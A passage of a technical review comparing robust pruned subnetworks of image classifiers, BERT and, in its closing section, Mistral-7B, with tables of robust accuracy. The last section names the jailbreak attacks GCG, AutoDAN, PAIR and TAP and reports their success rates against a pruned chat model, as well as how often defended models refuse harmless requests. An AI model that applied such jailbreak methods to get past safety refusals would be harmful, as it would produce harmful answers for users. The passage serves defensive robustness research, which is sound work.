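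A genetic search would take a lot of computation on the networks that Fu and colleagues used. A run of 200 generations with 100 masks requires up to 20,000 evaluations on the training set, and attacking every image would multiply the computation several times. The search could still be useful for robustness because it needs only a score for each mask. It could select masks by their accuracy under an attack that uses no gradients, so making gradients misleading would not improve a mask's score. The largest images in Schönberger and colleagues' experiments were handwritten digits of eight by eight pixels, so the idea is still far from being tested on CIFAR-10.

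## How robust untrained subnetworks are

*Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024) classified 26 methods for making networks both sparse and robust. Only one, the robust scratch tickets of Fu and colleagues, had no training step for the weights. To see how much robustness tickets lose without this step, one can compare a ticket with either of two adversarially trained networks, which are easy to confuse with each other.

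An untrained ticket can be compared with its own dense network after adversarial training, which shows how much robustness the network loses when most of its weights are removed and the rest stay random. It can also be compared with a smaller trained dense network that has about as many weights as the ticket. This second comparison shows whether it is better to select a given number of weights from a large random network or to train that many in a small one. Fu and colleagues mean the smaller network when they write that their tickets match or surpass trained networks "with comparable model sizes".

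### Results on CIFAR-10

Fu and colleagues searched for tickets in a ResNet18 and in a WideResNet32, which has about four times as many weights. They used PGD-20 attacks at $\epsilon = 8$ and averaged the results over three random seeds. The accuracies below are percentages, and those for the tickets were calculated from the differences the paper reports.

| Network | Weights kept | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
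|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, adversarially trained | 100% | 81.73 | 50.19 |
| ResNet18 ticket, untrained | 20% | 79.30 | 48.11 |
| WideResNet32, adversarially trained | 100% | 85.93 | 52.27 |
| WideResNet32 ticket, untrained | 10% | 83.45 | 51.33 |

Both tickets do slightly worse than the trained dense networks of the same architecture. The ResNet18 ticket scores 2.08 points lower in robust accuracy and 2.43 lower in natural accuracy (accuracy on clean images), and the WideResNet32 ticket scores 0.94 and 2.48 lower. The claim that tickets surpass trained networks comes from comparing the WideResNet32 ticket with the dense ResNet18. The ticket scores 1.14 points higher in robust accuracy and 1.72 higher in natural accuracy, with 60% fewer weights (about 4.5 million, compared with 11.2 million).

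This result is striking for weights that were never trained, but the dense WideResNet32 has only two points more robust accuracy than the dense ResNet18, despite having four times as many weights. A subnetwork that keeps nearly all of the larger network's robustness will therefore beat the smaller one.

Tickets that kept between 5% and 40% of the weights were close in robustness to their trained dense networks on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The dense networks are much less robust on CIFAR-100, at 26.94% for ResNet18 and 29.81% for WideResNet32. Fu and colleagues still found tickets on CIFAR-10 when they searched at $\epsilon = 12$ and $\epsilon = 16$.

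They also compared their tickets with Li and colleagues' winning tickets, whose weights are adversarially trained. On WideResNet32, Li and colleagues' ticket reached 50.48% robust accuracy with 20% of the weights, and the untrained ticket reached 51.39% with 10%. The comparison is informative because both tickets come from the same architecture, but the gap is less than one percentage point, and differences in the training recipe could easily explain it.

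### A different kind of perturbation

An attacker with a limit on each pixel must spread the change over the whole image, while one with a limit on the total length of the perturbation (the $L_2$ norm) can concentrate it on a few pixels. Fu and colleagues tested $L_2$ attacks on CIFAR-10 tickets that keep 10% of the weights, without repeating the search or training. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

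| Robust accuracy (%) under $L_2$ PGD | Limit 0.50 | Limit 1.71 | Limit 2.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, adversarially trained | 63.61 | 40.85 | 39.04 |
| ResNet18 ticket | 63.61 | 44.49 | 42.81 |
| WideResNet32, adversarially trained | 63.94 | 36.55 | 34.66 |
| WideResNet32 ticket | 66.93 | 45.56 | 43.87 |

Here the tickets beat even their own trained networks by up to nine points. Fu and colleagues conclude that tickets overfit less to the kind of attack used in the search.

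Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length $\sqrt{3072} \times 8/255 \approx 1.74$, so an attacker with an $L_2$ limit of 2.00 can make every change allowed by the usual per-pixel limit, and many others. Moving from the per-pixel limit to this $L_2$ limit lowers the dense WideResNet32's accuracy from 52.27% to 34.66%, but the ticket's only from about 51% to 43.87%. The ticket's smaller drop calls for some caution, because PGD results alone can't establish whether the ticket has fewer adversarial examples in the larger region or PGD is worse at finding them there.

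### Results on ImageNet

On ImageNet, Fu and colleagues took tickets from ResNet50 and ResNet101 and set their sparsity so that each ticket had about as many weights as a dense ResNet18.

| Network | Weights (millions) | $\epsilon$ | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, adversarially trained | 11.17 | 2 | 56.25 | 37.09 |
| ResNet50 ticket, 40% kept | 9.41 | 2 | 53.84 | 35.24 |
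| ResNet101 ticket, 25% kept | 10.62 | 2 | 60.56 | 40.65 |
| ResNet18, adversarially trained | 11.17 | 4 | 50.41 | 25.46 |
| ResNet50 ticket, 40% kept | 9.41 | 4 | 46.36 | 21.99 |
| ResNet101 ticket, 25% kept | 10.62 | 4 | 54.84 | 26.68 |

The ResNet101 ticket has higher robust accuracy than the dense ResNet18 at both limits, by 3.56 points at $\epsilon = 2$ and 1.22 points at $\epsilon = 4$, while the ResNet50 ticket has lower robust accuracy at both. This fits the existence theorems, which require the random network to be much larger than the one it imitates. ResNet101 has nearly four times as many weights as ResNet18, and ResNet50 has about twice as many. But ResNet101 is also much deeper, and that might help a sparse network however it is found.

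The table has no adversarially trained ResNet50 or ResNet101, so it doesn't show how far the tickets fall short of those networks. The result may also depend on a long search, which Fu and colleagues ran for 100 epochs. In *S2AP*, Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of search for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10. They left the search out of their ImageNet experiments because, they explain, accuracy without fine-tuning was too low after a moderate number of epochs.

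### Training the weights after the search

Neither a ticket's own dense network nor a smaller one has the ticket's sparse structure. To see what training adds within that structure, Fu and colleagues compared three versions of the same subnetwork:

- the ticket as found, with the weights left untrained
- the same mask with the same random weights, followed by adversarial training of those weights
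- the same mask with newly drawn random weights, followed by adversarial training

When the mask kept between 1% and 20% of the weights, training the original random weights usually gave the most robust subnetwork. The gain over the untrained ticket was small, from −0.22 to 3.52 points. Between 5% and 20%, training new random weights under the same mask gave no more robustness than the untrained ticket, and sometimes less. Natural accuracy followed a similar pattern, except on WideResNet32, where the trained new weights were slightly more accurate than the untrained ticket.

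These tests help show whether the robustness comes from the mask or from the particular random weights. In one sense it must come from the mask, because the search learns from the images almost entirely by choosing which weights to keep. Fu and colleagues argue similarly, citing earlier work suggesting that most of what a network learns in training is in the location of its weights.

The subnetwork's robustness depends on the match between the mask and the weights it was chosen for. When the weights are signed constants, the search can only keep each connection with its randomly assigned sign or remove it. Drawing new weights under the same mask flips about half of the remaining signs. Without further training, the resulting network should be little better than any other random network, although the paper does not report this test.

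The trained versions test whether the mask is also a good wiring pattern for training new weights from scratch. The evidence is mostly negative, since new weights need full adversarial training to reach the robustness the untrained ticket already has. A random mask with the same number of weights in each layer would be a useful control. If new weights trained equally well under it, the learned wiring would have no value of its own.

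Fu and colleagues describe the advantage of the original weights as a lottery ticket phenomenon, in which the ticket has won a better initialization. The analogy with Frankle and Carbin's winning tickets is loose, because those tickets start training as ordinary random subnetworks. A robust scratch ticket has already been through 160 epochs of adversarial search and starts with robust accuracy near 50%, so an advantage is to be expected.

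The results also differ from what Wang and colleagues found on VGG16, where new random weights trained about as well as inherited ones under the same mask. This is probably because they chose their mask by the magnitudes of trained weights, so it had no special fit with a particular set of random signs.

The untrained tickets lose their advantage when very few weights remain. With 1% of the weights left in WideResNet32, training new random weights gives a more robust network than leaving the original ones untrained. Adjusting each weight's value should matter more when there are few weights. Fu and colleagues' choice to keep the same share of weights in every layer may also contribute, since this worked badly for Liu and colleagues at 99% sparsity.

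### Keeping 1% of the weights

Liu and colleagues tested their own search at 99% sparsity and measured robustness with AutoAttack instead of PGD-20. Their main network was a ResNet34 with 21.3 million weights, all frozen at +1 or −1. They compared the subnetworks with dense networks and other pruning methods. The table gives robust accuracy in percent. "Full precision" means a weight can take any value, while binary weights can take only two. ImageNet100 is a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes.

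| Network | CIFAR-10, $\epsilon = 8$ | CIFAR-100, $\epsilon = 4$ | ImageNet100, $\epsilon = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained binary subnetwork, 1% kept | 45.06 | 34.83 | 33.04 |
| Dense, trained, full precision | 43.26 | 36.63 | 53.92 |
| Dense, trained, binary | 40.34 | 26.49 | 34.20 |
| Small dense, trained, full precision | 38.81 | 27.68 | 25.40 |
| FlyingBird, trained, 1% kept | 45.86 | 35.91 | 37.70 |
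| HYDRA, trained, 1% kept | 42.73 | 33.00 | 43.18 |

FlyingBird, from *Sparsity Winning Twice*, changes the mask while the weights train. HYDRA, the compression method of Sehwag and colleagues, trains the surviving weights after its mask search. Both results in the table use full-precision weights.

On CIFAR-10, the untrained subnetwork's robust accuracy is 1.8 points higher than that of the dense network it came from, with a hundredth of the weights, and 6.3 points higher than that of the small dense network. Its natural accuracy is 76.59%, compared with 80.99% for the dense network it came from.

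Both leads depend on the choice of baseline. Liu and colleagues trained two small dense networks of about 200,000 weights each, one with nearly the same number of channels throughout and one that widens with depth. The widening network scored 38.81% and the other scored 42.01%, but the paper's main comparison attributes the 38.81% to the network that doesn't widen. The subnetwork leads the better small network by about 3 points.

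An ordinary small network with about 1% of the weights came within 1.3 points of the dense ResNet34, so this training recipe made poor use of the larger network's capacity on CIFAR-10. TRADES, a form of adversarial training that explicitly balances natural accuracy and robustness, brought the same dense ResNet34 to 49.07%, four points above the untrained subnetwork. It raised the better small network only to 42.60%.

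The advantage over the dense network also disappears in other architectures. On CIFAR-10, the untrained subnetwork of a ResNet18 scored 39.65%, and the trained dense network scored 41.50%. For ResNet50, the scores were 42.72% and 43.24%. Both subnetworks scored far higher than small dense networks (28.13% and 26.03%), but those baselines look weak because the same small networks scored higher with binary weights (30.35% and 32.25%). A full-precision network can represent anything its binary version can, so training probably failed to find good full-precision weights.

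On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues ran their own search for 400 epochs and trained the dense networks for just as long, but they gave the other pruning methods only 100 to 200 epochs. FlyingBird still did slightly better after 100 epochs than the untrained subnetwork. The comparison has no error bars, and when Piras and colleagues ran HYDRA repeatedly, the standard deviations were as high as 1.4 points. The untrained subnetwork, the dense ResNet34 and FlyingBird are probably too close to rank on CIFAR-10.

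Separate results suggest that training the weights still helps at this sparsity. Piras and colleagues pruned a ResNet18 to 1% of its weights with HARP, a method that also learns how many weights each layer should keep. The network reached 42.24% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and their addition to HARP raised this to 42.98%. That is about three points above the untrained ResNet18 subnetwork. However, they used TRADES, so part of the difference may come from the loss.

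Networks with the same number of weights can also need different amounts of storage. A small dense network of 200,000 full-precision weights takes about 800 kilobytes at 32 bits each. The untrained subnetwork needs one bit for each sign and a mask recording which weights it keeps. With an efficient encoding, these take at most about 240 kilobytes, most of it for the mask. A small dense network with binary weights takes about 25 kilobytes, but the better of the two binary networks scored only 32.54%.

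### The gap on larger images

On ImageNet100, the untrained subnetwork reaches 33.04% robust accuracy, 21 points below its dense network's 53.92%. Its natural accuracy is also 20 points lower, at 58.94% compared with 78.98%. Subnetworks with frozen weights can come closer to dense accuracy on clean images alone. When Liu and colleagues ran the search without adversarial examples, the subnetwork reached 72.80% natural accuracy, 7.5 points below the 80.26% of an ordinarily trained dense network.

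Pruning is only part of the reason. A dense ResNet34 with all its weights trained reaches only 34.20% if the weights must be binary, so the restriction to two values causes a drop of nearly 20 points by itself. The untrained subnetwork has only 1% as many weights as this binary network and does almost as well. HYDRA's full-precision subnetwork, also with 1% of the weights, reaches 43.18%. On this dataset, being able to adjust the weights' values seems to matter a great deal for robustness.

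Replacing the binary weights with frozen full-precision ones would not necessarily fix this, because the search could not adjust those either, and weights of a single magnitude worked best in Fu and colleagues' tests. A wider random network would give the search more to choose from. The ImageNet100 search was also shorter than the CIFAR-10 search, with 100 epochs and a one-step attack, but the dense networks had the same restrictions.

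These results agree with those of Fu and colleagues on ImageNet more than they appear to, because in both cases an untrained subnetwork of a large network can beat a trained network of about its own size. The ImageNet100 experiment adds the missing comparison between the subnetwork and the dense network it came from, and the subnetwork does much worse.

### Comparison with the most robust networks

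Nearly all of these baselines are standard architectures trained only on the original images. The most robust classifiers are much larger and are trained on far more data. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by robust accuracy, measured with AutoAttack and any stronger attack that has since lowered the score. The table compares some of its CIFAR-10 entries at $\epsilon = 8$ with the untrained subnetwork of Liu and colleagues.

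| Network | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, with 300 million synthetic images | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| ResNet18, with 100 million synthetic images | 87.35 | 58.50 |
| WideResNet-28-10, compressed with HYDRA, with extra data | 88.98 | 57.14 |
| ResNet18, no extra data | 85.71 | 52.48 |
| Untrained ResNet34 subnetwork, 1% kept | 76.59 | 45.06 |
| WideResNet-34-10, with the 2017 method of Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.04 |

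The top network on the leaderboard, from Bartoldson and colleagues, is almost 29 percentage points more robust than the untrained subnetwork. Fu and colleagues' best tickets are also far behind it, at about 49% under AutoAttack. The untrained subnetwork's 45.06% would rank 78th among the 98 defended networks on the leaderboard, one percentage point above the original method of Mądry and colleagues.

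The leaderboard may understate the gap, since its newest CIFAR-10 entries date from 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed Bartoldson and colleagues' network in first place. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives the top score as 75.28%, for a version of that network with an extra operation added after training. A stronger attack has since reduced its score to 73.10%, so even a result under AutoAttack can be too high.

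Untrained subnetworks also lose more natural accuracy. Bunzel estimates that the CIFAR-10 networks on the leaderboard are on average 7.6 points less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. The untrained ResNet34 subnetwork is 18.2 points below an ordinarily trained ResNet34, and the adversarially trained dense version is 13.8 points below.

On ImageNet at $\epsilon = 4$, the 30 networks in Bunzel's survey average 46.69% accuracy under AutoAttack. The ResNet101 ticket has 26.68% accuracy under PGD, a weaker attack.

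Much of the leading models' advantage comes from size and data rather than from training weights instead of selecting them. The ResNet18 trained on 100 million synthetic images scores 6 points higher than the best listed ResNet18 without extra data. A mask search could use the same images, and a larger random network would give it more weights to choose from. Neither Fu and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tried the extra data, so their results do not show how robust an untrained subnetwork could become with the leading models' resources.

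## Robust subnetworks inside trained networks

The same mask search can start from a trained network instead of a randomly initialized one. It still doesn't change the weights, but it selects from ones that training has already adjusted.

### Training for one goal and searching for another

Sehwag and colleagues trained three VGG16 networks on CIFAR-10, one for natural accuracy, one for accuracy under PGD, and one for certified accuracy. In each network they then searched for three masks, one for each goal. Every mask removed half of the weights, and the other half got no further training.

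Certified accuracy is the share of images that are classified correctly and provably remain so under any perturbation within a limit. Sehwag and colleagues obtained their proofs by randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. A small perturbation cannot overturn a large enough majority. At their settings, the winning class needs about 96% of the votes for the proof to hold. The perturbation limit corresponds to about 2/255 per pixel, far below the 8/255 they used for PGD, so the last two columns of the table cannot be compared with each other. All figures are percentages.

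| Goal in training, with the dense network's score | Natural accuracy, mask searched for it | PGD accuracy at $\epsilon = 8$, mask searched for it | Certified accuracy at $\epsilon = 2$, mask searched for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural accuracy (95.0) | 95.0 | 43.5 | 53.0 |
| Accuracy under PGD (51.9) | 94.1 | 51.4 | 63.6 |
| Certified accuracy (61.1) | 93.7 | 48.8 | 60.7 |

The dense network trained on clean images had 0% accuracy under PGD. Removing half of its weights raised this to 43.5%, only 8.4 points below the adversarially trained network. The search for which weights to remove took 20 epochs, compared with 100 for adversarial training. The same network's certified accuracy of 53.0% does not depend on the strength of any attack.

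A mask can also undo the effects of adversarial training. The adversarially trained VGG16 classified 82.7% of clean images correctly, and a mask chosen for natural accuracy raised this to 94.1%, within one percentage point of the accuracy of the network trained on clean images. The best certified accuracy in the table, 63.6%, came from the network trained against PGD rather than the one trained for certification.

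A random network of this size should also contain robust subnetworks, so finding one in an ordinarily trained network doesn't show that the training helped. Showing that would require running the same search in a random VGG16. Sehwag and colleagues report only the score that each mask was chosen for, so the table doesn't show how much natural accuracy the 43.5% subnetwork lost. Their adversarial training on CIFAR-10 also used 500,000 extra images with machine-generated labels, which makes the scores hard to compare with those of Fu and colleagues.

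### Starting the search from the trained weights

HYDRA uses the same kind of score search as edge-popup, but its scores start from the trained weights instead of random values. For layer $i$ with weights $\theta_i$, they start at

$$s_i^{(0)} = \sqrt{\frac{6}{n_i}} \cdot \frac{\theta_i}{\max |\theta_i|}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of inputs to each neuron. The mask keeps the scores of largest magnitude, so at first it is the mask that magnitude pruning would choose in each layer. The search then looks for improvements.

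Starting the search from the scaled scores made a large difference in the main compression experiments, where Sehwag and colleagues retrained the surviving weights after the search. With 90% of VGG16's weights removed, robust accuracy was about 45% when the search started from random scores, 47.7% with magnitude pruning and no search, and 49.5% when the search started from the scaled scores. At 99% sparsity, the figures were about 36.5%, 34.1% and 41.7%, respectively.

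The size of the scores matters as well as their order. At 99% sparsity and before any retraining, leaving out the factor $\sqrt{6/n_i}$ lowered robust accuracy from 35.8% to 31.6%. In a layer with 512 input channels and 3×3 kernels, the factor is about 0.036. Each update can reorder small scores more easily, which probably explains part of the gain. Sehwag and colleagues also measured larger gradients throughout searches that started from scaled scores.

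### Are trained weights better than random ones?

Fu and colleagues compared subnetworks found in adversarially trained, ordinarily trained and random weights; HYDRA lacks the comparison with random weights. They used ResNet18 and WideResNet32 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. When the same fraction of weights was kept, the adversarially trained networks contained the most robust subnetworks, followed by the random networks and then the ordinarily trained ones. Even the subnetworks of ordinarily trained networks had decent robustness, while the dense versions of those networks had almost none. The order was the same on ResNet18 at $\epsilon = 12$ and $\epsilon = 16$, but the gap between random and ordinarily trained weights was wider.

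Subnetworks with adversarially trained weights did best. On ResNet18, they also beat robust scratch tickets whose weights Fu and colleagues had trained adversarially after the search, so training the whole network and then choosing a subnetwork worked better than choosing one and then training it. Ye and colleagues' small MNIST networks showed the same pattern. Pruning a wide network succeeded where training a narrow one failed.

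Surprisingly, it seems harder to find robust subnetworks in an ordinarily trained network than in one with random weights. To explain this, Fu and colleagues added random noise of size $\epsilon$ to CIFAR-10 images and measured how much it changed the output of ResNet18's last convolutional layer. The output changed much more in the ordinarily trained network than in the adversarially trained one. They infer that a network so sensitive to small changes is a poor place to look for robust subnetworks.

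However, sensitivity to random noise is a poor guide to sensitivity under attack. For example, one linear function of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image might have a single weight of 1, and another might have 3,072 weights of about 0.018 each. If every value is randomly raised or lowered by $\epsilon$, both outputs typically move by about $\epsilon$. An attacker who can change each value by up to $\epsilon$ can move the first output by at most $\epsilon$, but the second by about $55\epsilon$. Another limitation is that the measurement covers the dense networks, before the search has removed anything. Low sensitivity alone also doesn't make features useful, since a network that gave every image the same features would have a distance of zero.

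Another possible explanation for the ranking is that the ordinarily trained networks did worse because their weights vary in magnitude within each layer, not because they had learned fragile features. The random weights in this comparison were signed constants, which have a single magnitude per layer and had given the most robust scratch tickets. A comparison with tickets from normally distributed random weights would help to separate the two explanations. The search settings that Fu and colleagues list also don't include scaled initial scores, which might have helped the trained networks.

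The ranking is good evidence that ordinary training did not help this particular search. The feature distances fit Fu and colleagues' explanation but add little support for it.

### Moving to another dataset

One practical advantage of random weights is that they aren't fitted to a particular task, so a device could store one random network and a separate mask for each dataset. An adversarially trained network has already adapted to its training images, so it may be less useful for other images.

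To test this, Fu and colleagues trained a ResNet18 adversarially on CIFAR-10, gave it a new random last layer, and searched it for a robust CIFAR-100 mask. The resulting subnetworks were less robust than scratch tickets at every remaining ratio, by 1.68 points with 5% of the weights left. They were also less robust than subnetworks of a ResNet18 trained adversarially on CIFAR-100 itself. Scratch tickets were also more robust when Fu and colleagues transferred networks between CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, by up to 2.75 points on SVHN. These gaps are small, and a network trained on more varied images than CIFAR-10's might transfer better.

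In *Robust Tickets Can Transfer Better*, Fu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) compared subnetworks of ResNet18 and ResNet50 networks that had been trained on ImageNet, either adversarially or ordinarily. They judged the subnetworks mostly by natural accuracy on a new dataset. In one set of experiments, they froze the weights and learned only a mask for CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, using clean images. The adversarially trained networks consistently gave more accurate subnetworks, even though robustness was not the goal.

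The advantage was largest when the subnetwork served as a fixed feature extractor. With ResNet50 on CIFAR-100, training only a new classifier on top of the frozen subnetwork gave over 11.75 points more accuracy with adversarially trained weights, at sparsities up to 92%. When all the surviving weights were trained too, the advantage at 70% sparsity was 1.95 points. Adversarially trained weights gave better results on seven of 12 datasets, equal results on three and worse results on two. The seven included all six of the datasets that differed most from ImageNet by a standard measure of distance between image collections.

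Fu, Yuan and colleagues also measured accuracy under attack after iterative pruning and further training. With 89.26% of the weights removed, ResNet18 scored 47.69% when it came from adversarial training and 19.90% when it came from ordinary training. For ResNet50, the scores were 55.32% and 30.79%. These figures are reported without the attack's name or perturbation limit. The attack was probably much milder than $\epsilon = 8$, where ordinarily trained networks usually score near zero. The pruning also differed, because only the adversarially trained networks had attacked images in their pruning rounds.

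None of these experiments compares ImageNet-trained and randomly initialized networks as starting points for finding robust subnetworks on a new dataset. The evidence for scratch tickets' advantage therefore comes only from networks trained on small datasets.

### Double-win tickets

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Efficient Double-Win Lottery Tickets from Robust Pre-training*, set a stricter test for subnetworks that move between datasets. They prune a network trained on ImageNet and then train the surviving weights on a new dataset, in two separate runs. To count as a double-win ticket, a subnetwork must match its dense network on three measures:

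- natural accuracy after ordinary training
- natural accuracy after adversarial training
- robust accuracy after adversarial training

The weights do change after pruning, so these are winning tickets that start from pretrained weights instead of random ones. Chen and colleagues pruned a ResNet50 entirely on ImageNet, removing 20% of the remaining weights per round and resetting the others to their pretrained values each time. They counted a subnetwork as "matching" if it came within one standard deviation of the dense network over three runs. They measured robustness with PGD-20 at $\epsilon = 8$. The table gives the highest sparsity of any double-win ticket they found.

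| Training on ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.26% | 73.79% | 0% |
| Adversarial, one-step attack | 89.26% | 79.03% | 79.03% |
| Adversarial, PGD | 91.41% | 83.22% | 96.48% |

Adversarial pretraining allowed more pruning on every dataset, but the gain varied widely. On CIFAR-10, it raised the share of weights that could be pruned from 89.26% to 91.41%, a difference of one pruning round. On SVHN, it allowed fifteen rounds, compared with none without it.

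The dense baseline may also have been weak. In a separate check on CIFAR-10, the dense ResNet50 with PGD pretraining had 47.11% robust accuracy, less than the 50.19% that Fu and colleagues got from a dense ResNet18 without pretraining. The ticket with 89.26% of its weights removed scored 56.00%, so pruning appears to have helped. On adversarial images made for another network, the ticket scored 62.79% and the dense network 55.54%. Chen and colleagues take this as proof that misleading gradients did not cause the gain. The result makes misleading gradients a less likely explanation but does not rule them out, because attacks made for another network are weaker than attacks on the ticket itself.

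Ordinary and adversarial training between pruning rounds gave almost the same results, with both reaching highest sparsities of 91.41% on CIFAR-10 and 83.22% on CIFAR-100. Pruning the PGD-pretrained network once by magnitude, with no retraining, came within one pruning round of these sparsities. The magnitudes of the pretrained weights evidently already contained most of the useful information. Adversarial training on the new dataset came later, so the mask did not have to supply the robustness itself.

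The three kinds of pretraining led to quite different masks. At 73.79% sparsity, the overlap between any two of them (weights kept by both, divided by weights kept by either) was below 20%. Two random masks of that sparsity would overlap by about 15%. The masks therefore show no sign of a common robust wiring pattern, though the same connection may serve different purposes in separately trained networks.

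Sparse tickets were especially useful with little data. With 10% or 1% of the new dataset's training images, tickets from PGD pretraining beat their own dense network by up to 8.97 points in robust accuracy. With this little data, pretraining with the one-step attack worked better than pretraining with PGD at moderate sparsity, by up to 18.49 points on SVHN. Chen and colleagues suggest that one-step pretraining leads to flatter minima of the loss, which would make the result less sensitive to small changes.

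### Masks for BERT

Words, unlike pixels, cannot be changed by a small amount such as 8/255, so text attacks replace or misspell them while trying to preserve the meaning. TextFooler finds the words that matter most to the classifier and tries synonyms, BERT-Attack uses a language model to propose replacements, and TextBugger also alters individual characters. A mask search needs gradients, so it perturbs the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words in the model) instead of using the attacks that appear in the test.

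Zheng, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Lottery Tickets for Pre-trained Language Models*, searched BERT, a language model with about 110 million weights, for robust subnetworks. Each weight has a random gate $m$ whose distribution the search can adjust:

$$s = \text{sigmoid}\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\log\frac{u}{1-u} + \log \alpha\Big)\Big), \qquad m = \min\big(1, \max(0,\; 1.2\,s - 0.1)\big)$$

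Here $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1, $\beta$ controls how sharply the gate switches, and $\alpha$ is the learned parameter. A larger $\alpha$ makes the gate more likely to be open. Stretching and clipping make the gate exactly 0 when $s$ is below 1/12 and exactly 1 when $s$ is above 11/12. Between those points the gate varies smoothly, so the search has true gradients, as in Tsayag and Lindenbaum's method.

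The search minimizes the loss on perturbed embeddings plus a penalty on the expected share of gates that are at least partly open. After 20 epochs, Zheng and colleagues remove the weights with the lowest $\alpha$ and reset the rest to their pretrained values. They then train the remaining weights on the task for three epochs in the ordinary way, so only the mask comes from adversarial examples.

The table gives natural accuracy followed by accuracy under TextFooler, both in percent. IMDB contains film reviews, SST-2 contains single sentences from film reviews, and AG News contains news articles sorted by topic. FreeLB is a form of adversarial training on embeddings.

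| Method | IMDB, 20% removed | AG News, 40% removed | SST-2, 30% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense BERT, ordinary training | 94.1 / 12.2 | 94.7 / 14.9 | 92.0 / 5.0 |
| Dense BERT, FreeLB | 94.8 / 27.2 | 95.2 / 24.3 | 91.6 / 14.4 |
| Standard winning ticket | 94.0 / 7.2 | 93.7 / 11.0 | 92.1 / 4.1 |
| Random mask | 93.1 / 7.4 | 94.0 / 6.3 | 83.2 / 2.4 |
| Robust ticket | 93.8 / 55.6 | 94.9 / 28.5 | 90.9 / 26.7 |

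The robust tickets did best under TextFooler on all three datasets, and on three others that involve comparing pairs of sentences. Standard winning tickets were more fragile than BERT itself. On IMDB, accuracy under TextFooler fell from 55.6% to 5.4% when the search left out the adversarial loss, and to 15.1% when it chose the mask by iterative magnitude pruning instead.

The pretrained weights mattered more than the mask. With the same mask but new random weights, accuracy under attack was 0.2% on IMDB and 2.1% on SST-2. Zheng and colleagues also kept the ticket's pretrained weights, replaced the removed weights with new random ones, and trained the whole network. On SST-2, this network reached 27.5% after ten epochs, slightly more than the ticket. On IMDB it reached only 18.6%, so the mask contributed there.

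For each dataset, Zheng and colleagues tried sparsities from 10% to 90% and reported the most robust result, which favours their method somewhat. Their masks are much denser than those for image classifiers. Robustness rose with sparsity up to a point and then fell faster than natural accuracy.

### Finding BERT's mask early

Zheng and colleagues' search takes longer than adversarial training. Xi, Zheng and colleagues showed in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Robust Early-Bird Tickets* that a good mask can appear after 0.15 to 0.3 epochs. Their masks are structured, meaning that they remove whole attention heads (units that combine information from different words) and neurons between layers. Each head and neuron has an importance coefficient, which adversarial training adjusts together with the weights. A penalty pushes the coefficients of unimportant heads and neurons towards zero.

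Every 0.05 epochs, the method compares the current mask with the previous one. It stops once the difference has stayed below 0.1 for five checks in a row. It then removes a sixth of the heads and 20% to 40% of the neurons, resets the surviving weights to their pretrained values, and trains them in the ordinary way for ten epochs.

| Accuracy under TextFooler (%) | IMDB | SST-2 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
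| Dense BERT, ordinary training | 11.8 | 17.9 | 28.6 |
| Dense BERT, adversarial training with PGD | 30.2 | 18.1 | 36.8 |
| Dense BERT, FreeLB | 35.0 | 29.4 | 34.8 |
| Zheng and colleagues' tickets | 58.6 | 28.6 | 35.2 |
| Early tickets | 63.8 | 28.8 | 41.0 |

The early tickets took between a seventh and a fourteenth as long to produce as PGD training. They were also slightly faster to produce than an ordinarily trained dense BERT, because training the smaller network saves more time than the short search takes. Natural accuracy was within 0.3 points of ordinary training on IMDB and AG News, and higher than ordinary training on SST-2.

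The gains on SST-2 and AG News look smaller here because the ordinary baseline is stronger. Zheng and colleagues trained dense BERT for three epochs, and it scored 5.0% on SST-2 and 14.9% on AG News. After ten epochs in these experiments, it scored 17.9% and 28.6%. Some of a mask's apparent robustness could therefore come from longer training, at least on these two datasets. The evidence for the masks is clearest on IMDB, where longer training didn't help the dense network and random structured masks scored only 6.2%.

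The robustness of these tickets also depends heavily on how the mask divides its cuts between layers. On IMDB, removing the same share of heads and neurons from every layer gave 1.2% accuracy under the TextFooler attack, while ranking them across the whole network gave 63.8%. Accuracy on clean text was almost the same, at 91.5% and 91.7% respectively.

In both BERT methods, ordinary training after pruning did not erase the tickets' robustness, although it leaves image classifiers with almost none. But the attacks are hardly comparable, because TextFooler tries a limited list of synonyms while PGD can adjust every pixel. Neither group tested the tickets against worst-case perturbations of the embeddings, which would be closer to the image experiments.

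### Pruning large language models against jailbreaks

For chat models, the adversarial input is usually a jailbreak, a prompt written to get an answer the model would normally refuse. There is no perturbation limit, and an attack succeeds if the answer is harmful.

In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) searched for a mask in Mistral-7B, an open-weight chat model, without training any weights. They collected the model's own safe and unsafe answers and scored each weight by its magnitude times the strength of the signals reaching it while the model wrote those answers. A weight was a candidate for removal if its score was much higher for unsafe answers than for safe ones. They removed 10% of the weights in one component at a time and kept the versions that made unsafe answers less likely while preserving safe ones. They stopped once about 3% of the model's weights were gone.

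Si and colleagues tested the result with four attacks. GCG uses gradients to find a string of characters to add to the request, AutoDAN evolves readable prompts, and PAIR and TAP use another language model to rewrite the request. They also tested a defence that adds 775 tokens of safety instructions to every prompt.

| | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | TAP | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
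| Original model | 53.2% | 45.7% | 54.0% | 51.2% | 22.7% |
| Pruned model | 17.5% | 0.67% | 21.8% | 13.5% | 46.0% |
| Original model with safety instructions | 0% | 2.0% | 8.33% | 4.33% | 59.7% |

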